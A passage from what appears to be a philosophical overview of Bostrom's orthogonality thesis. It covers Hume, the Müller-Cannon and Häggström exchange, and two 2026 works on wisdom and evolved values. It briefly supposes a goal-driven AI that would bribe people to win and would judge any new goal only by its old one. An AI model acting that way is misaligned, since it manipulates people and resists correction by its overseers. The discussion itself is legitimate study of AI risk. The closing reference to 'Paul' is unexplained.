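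Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong. Even if some beliefs did motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent mind might never acquire them. A sufficiently alien system might have nothing like beliefs and desires. Bostrom suggests calling such a system an "optimization process", and a constitutivist might call it a shmagent. The thesis is also compatible with moral realism, because a superb planner could lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts.

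Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reply that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. They ask why a machine built to win at Go, if it can think beyond the game and realise that bribery would help, couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine could consider the question, but would judge any new goal by the goal it already had. We could be sure that it would change its goal only if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then be moved to follow.

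*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the thesis and treats asking whether a goal is worth pursuing as wisdom, not intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects it, arguing that evolved creatures learn and reason to survive, so their intelligence is never free of values. That may be true of every evolved mind, but it doesn't rule out intelligence without values in minds with other origins. A mind can also have many values without having any particular one, as Paul's does.
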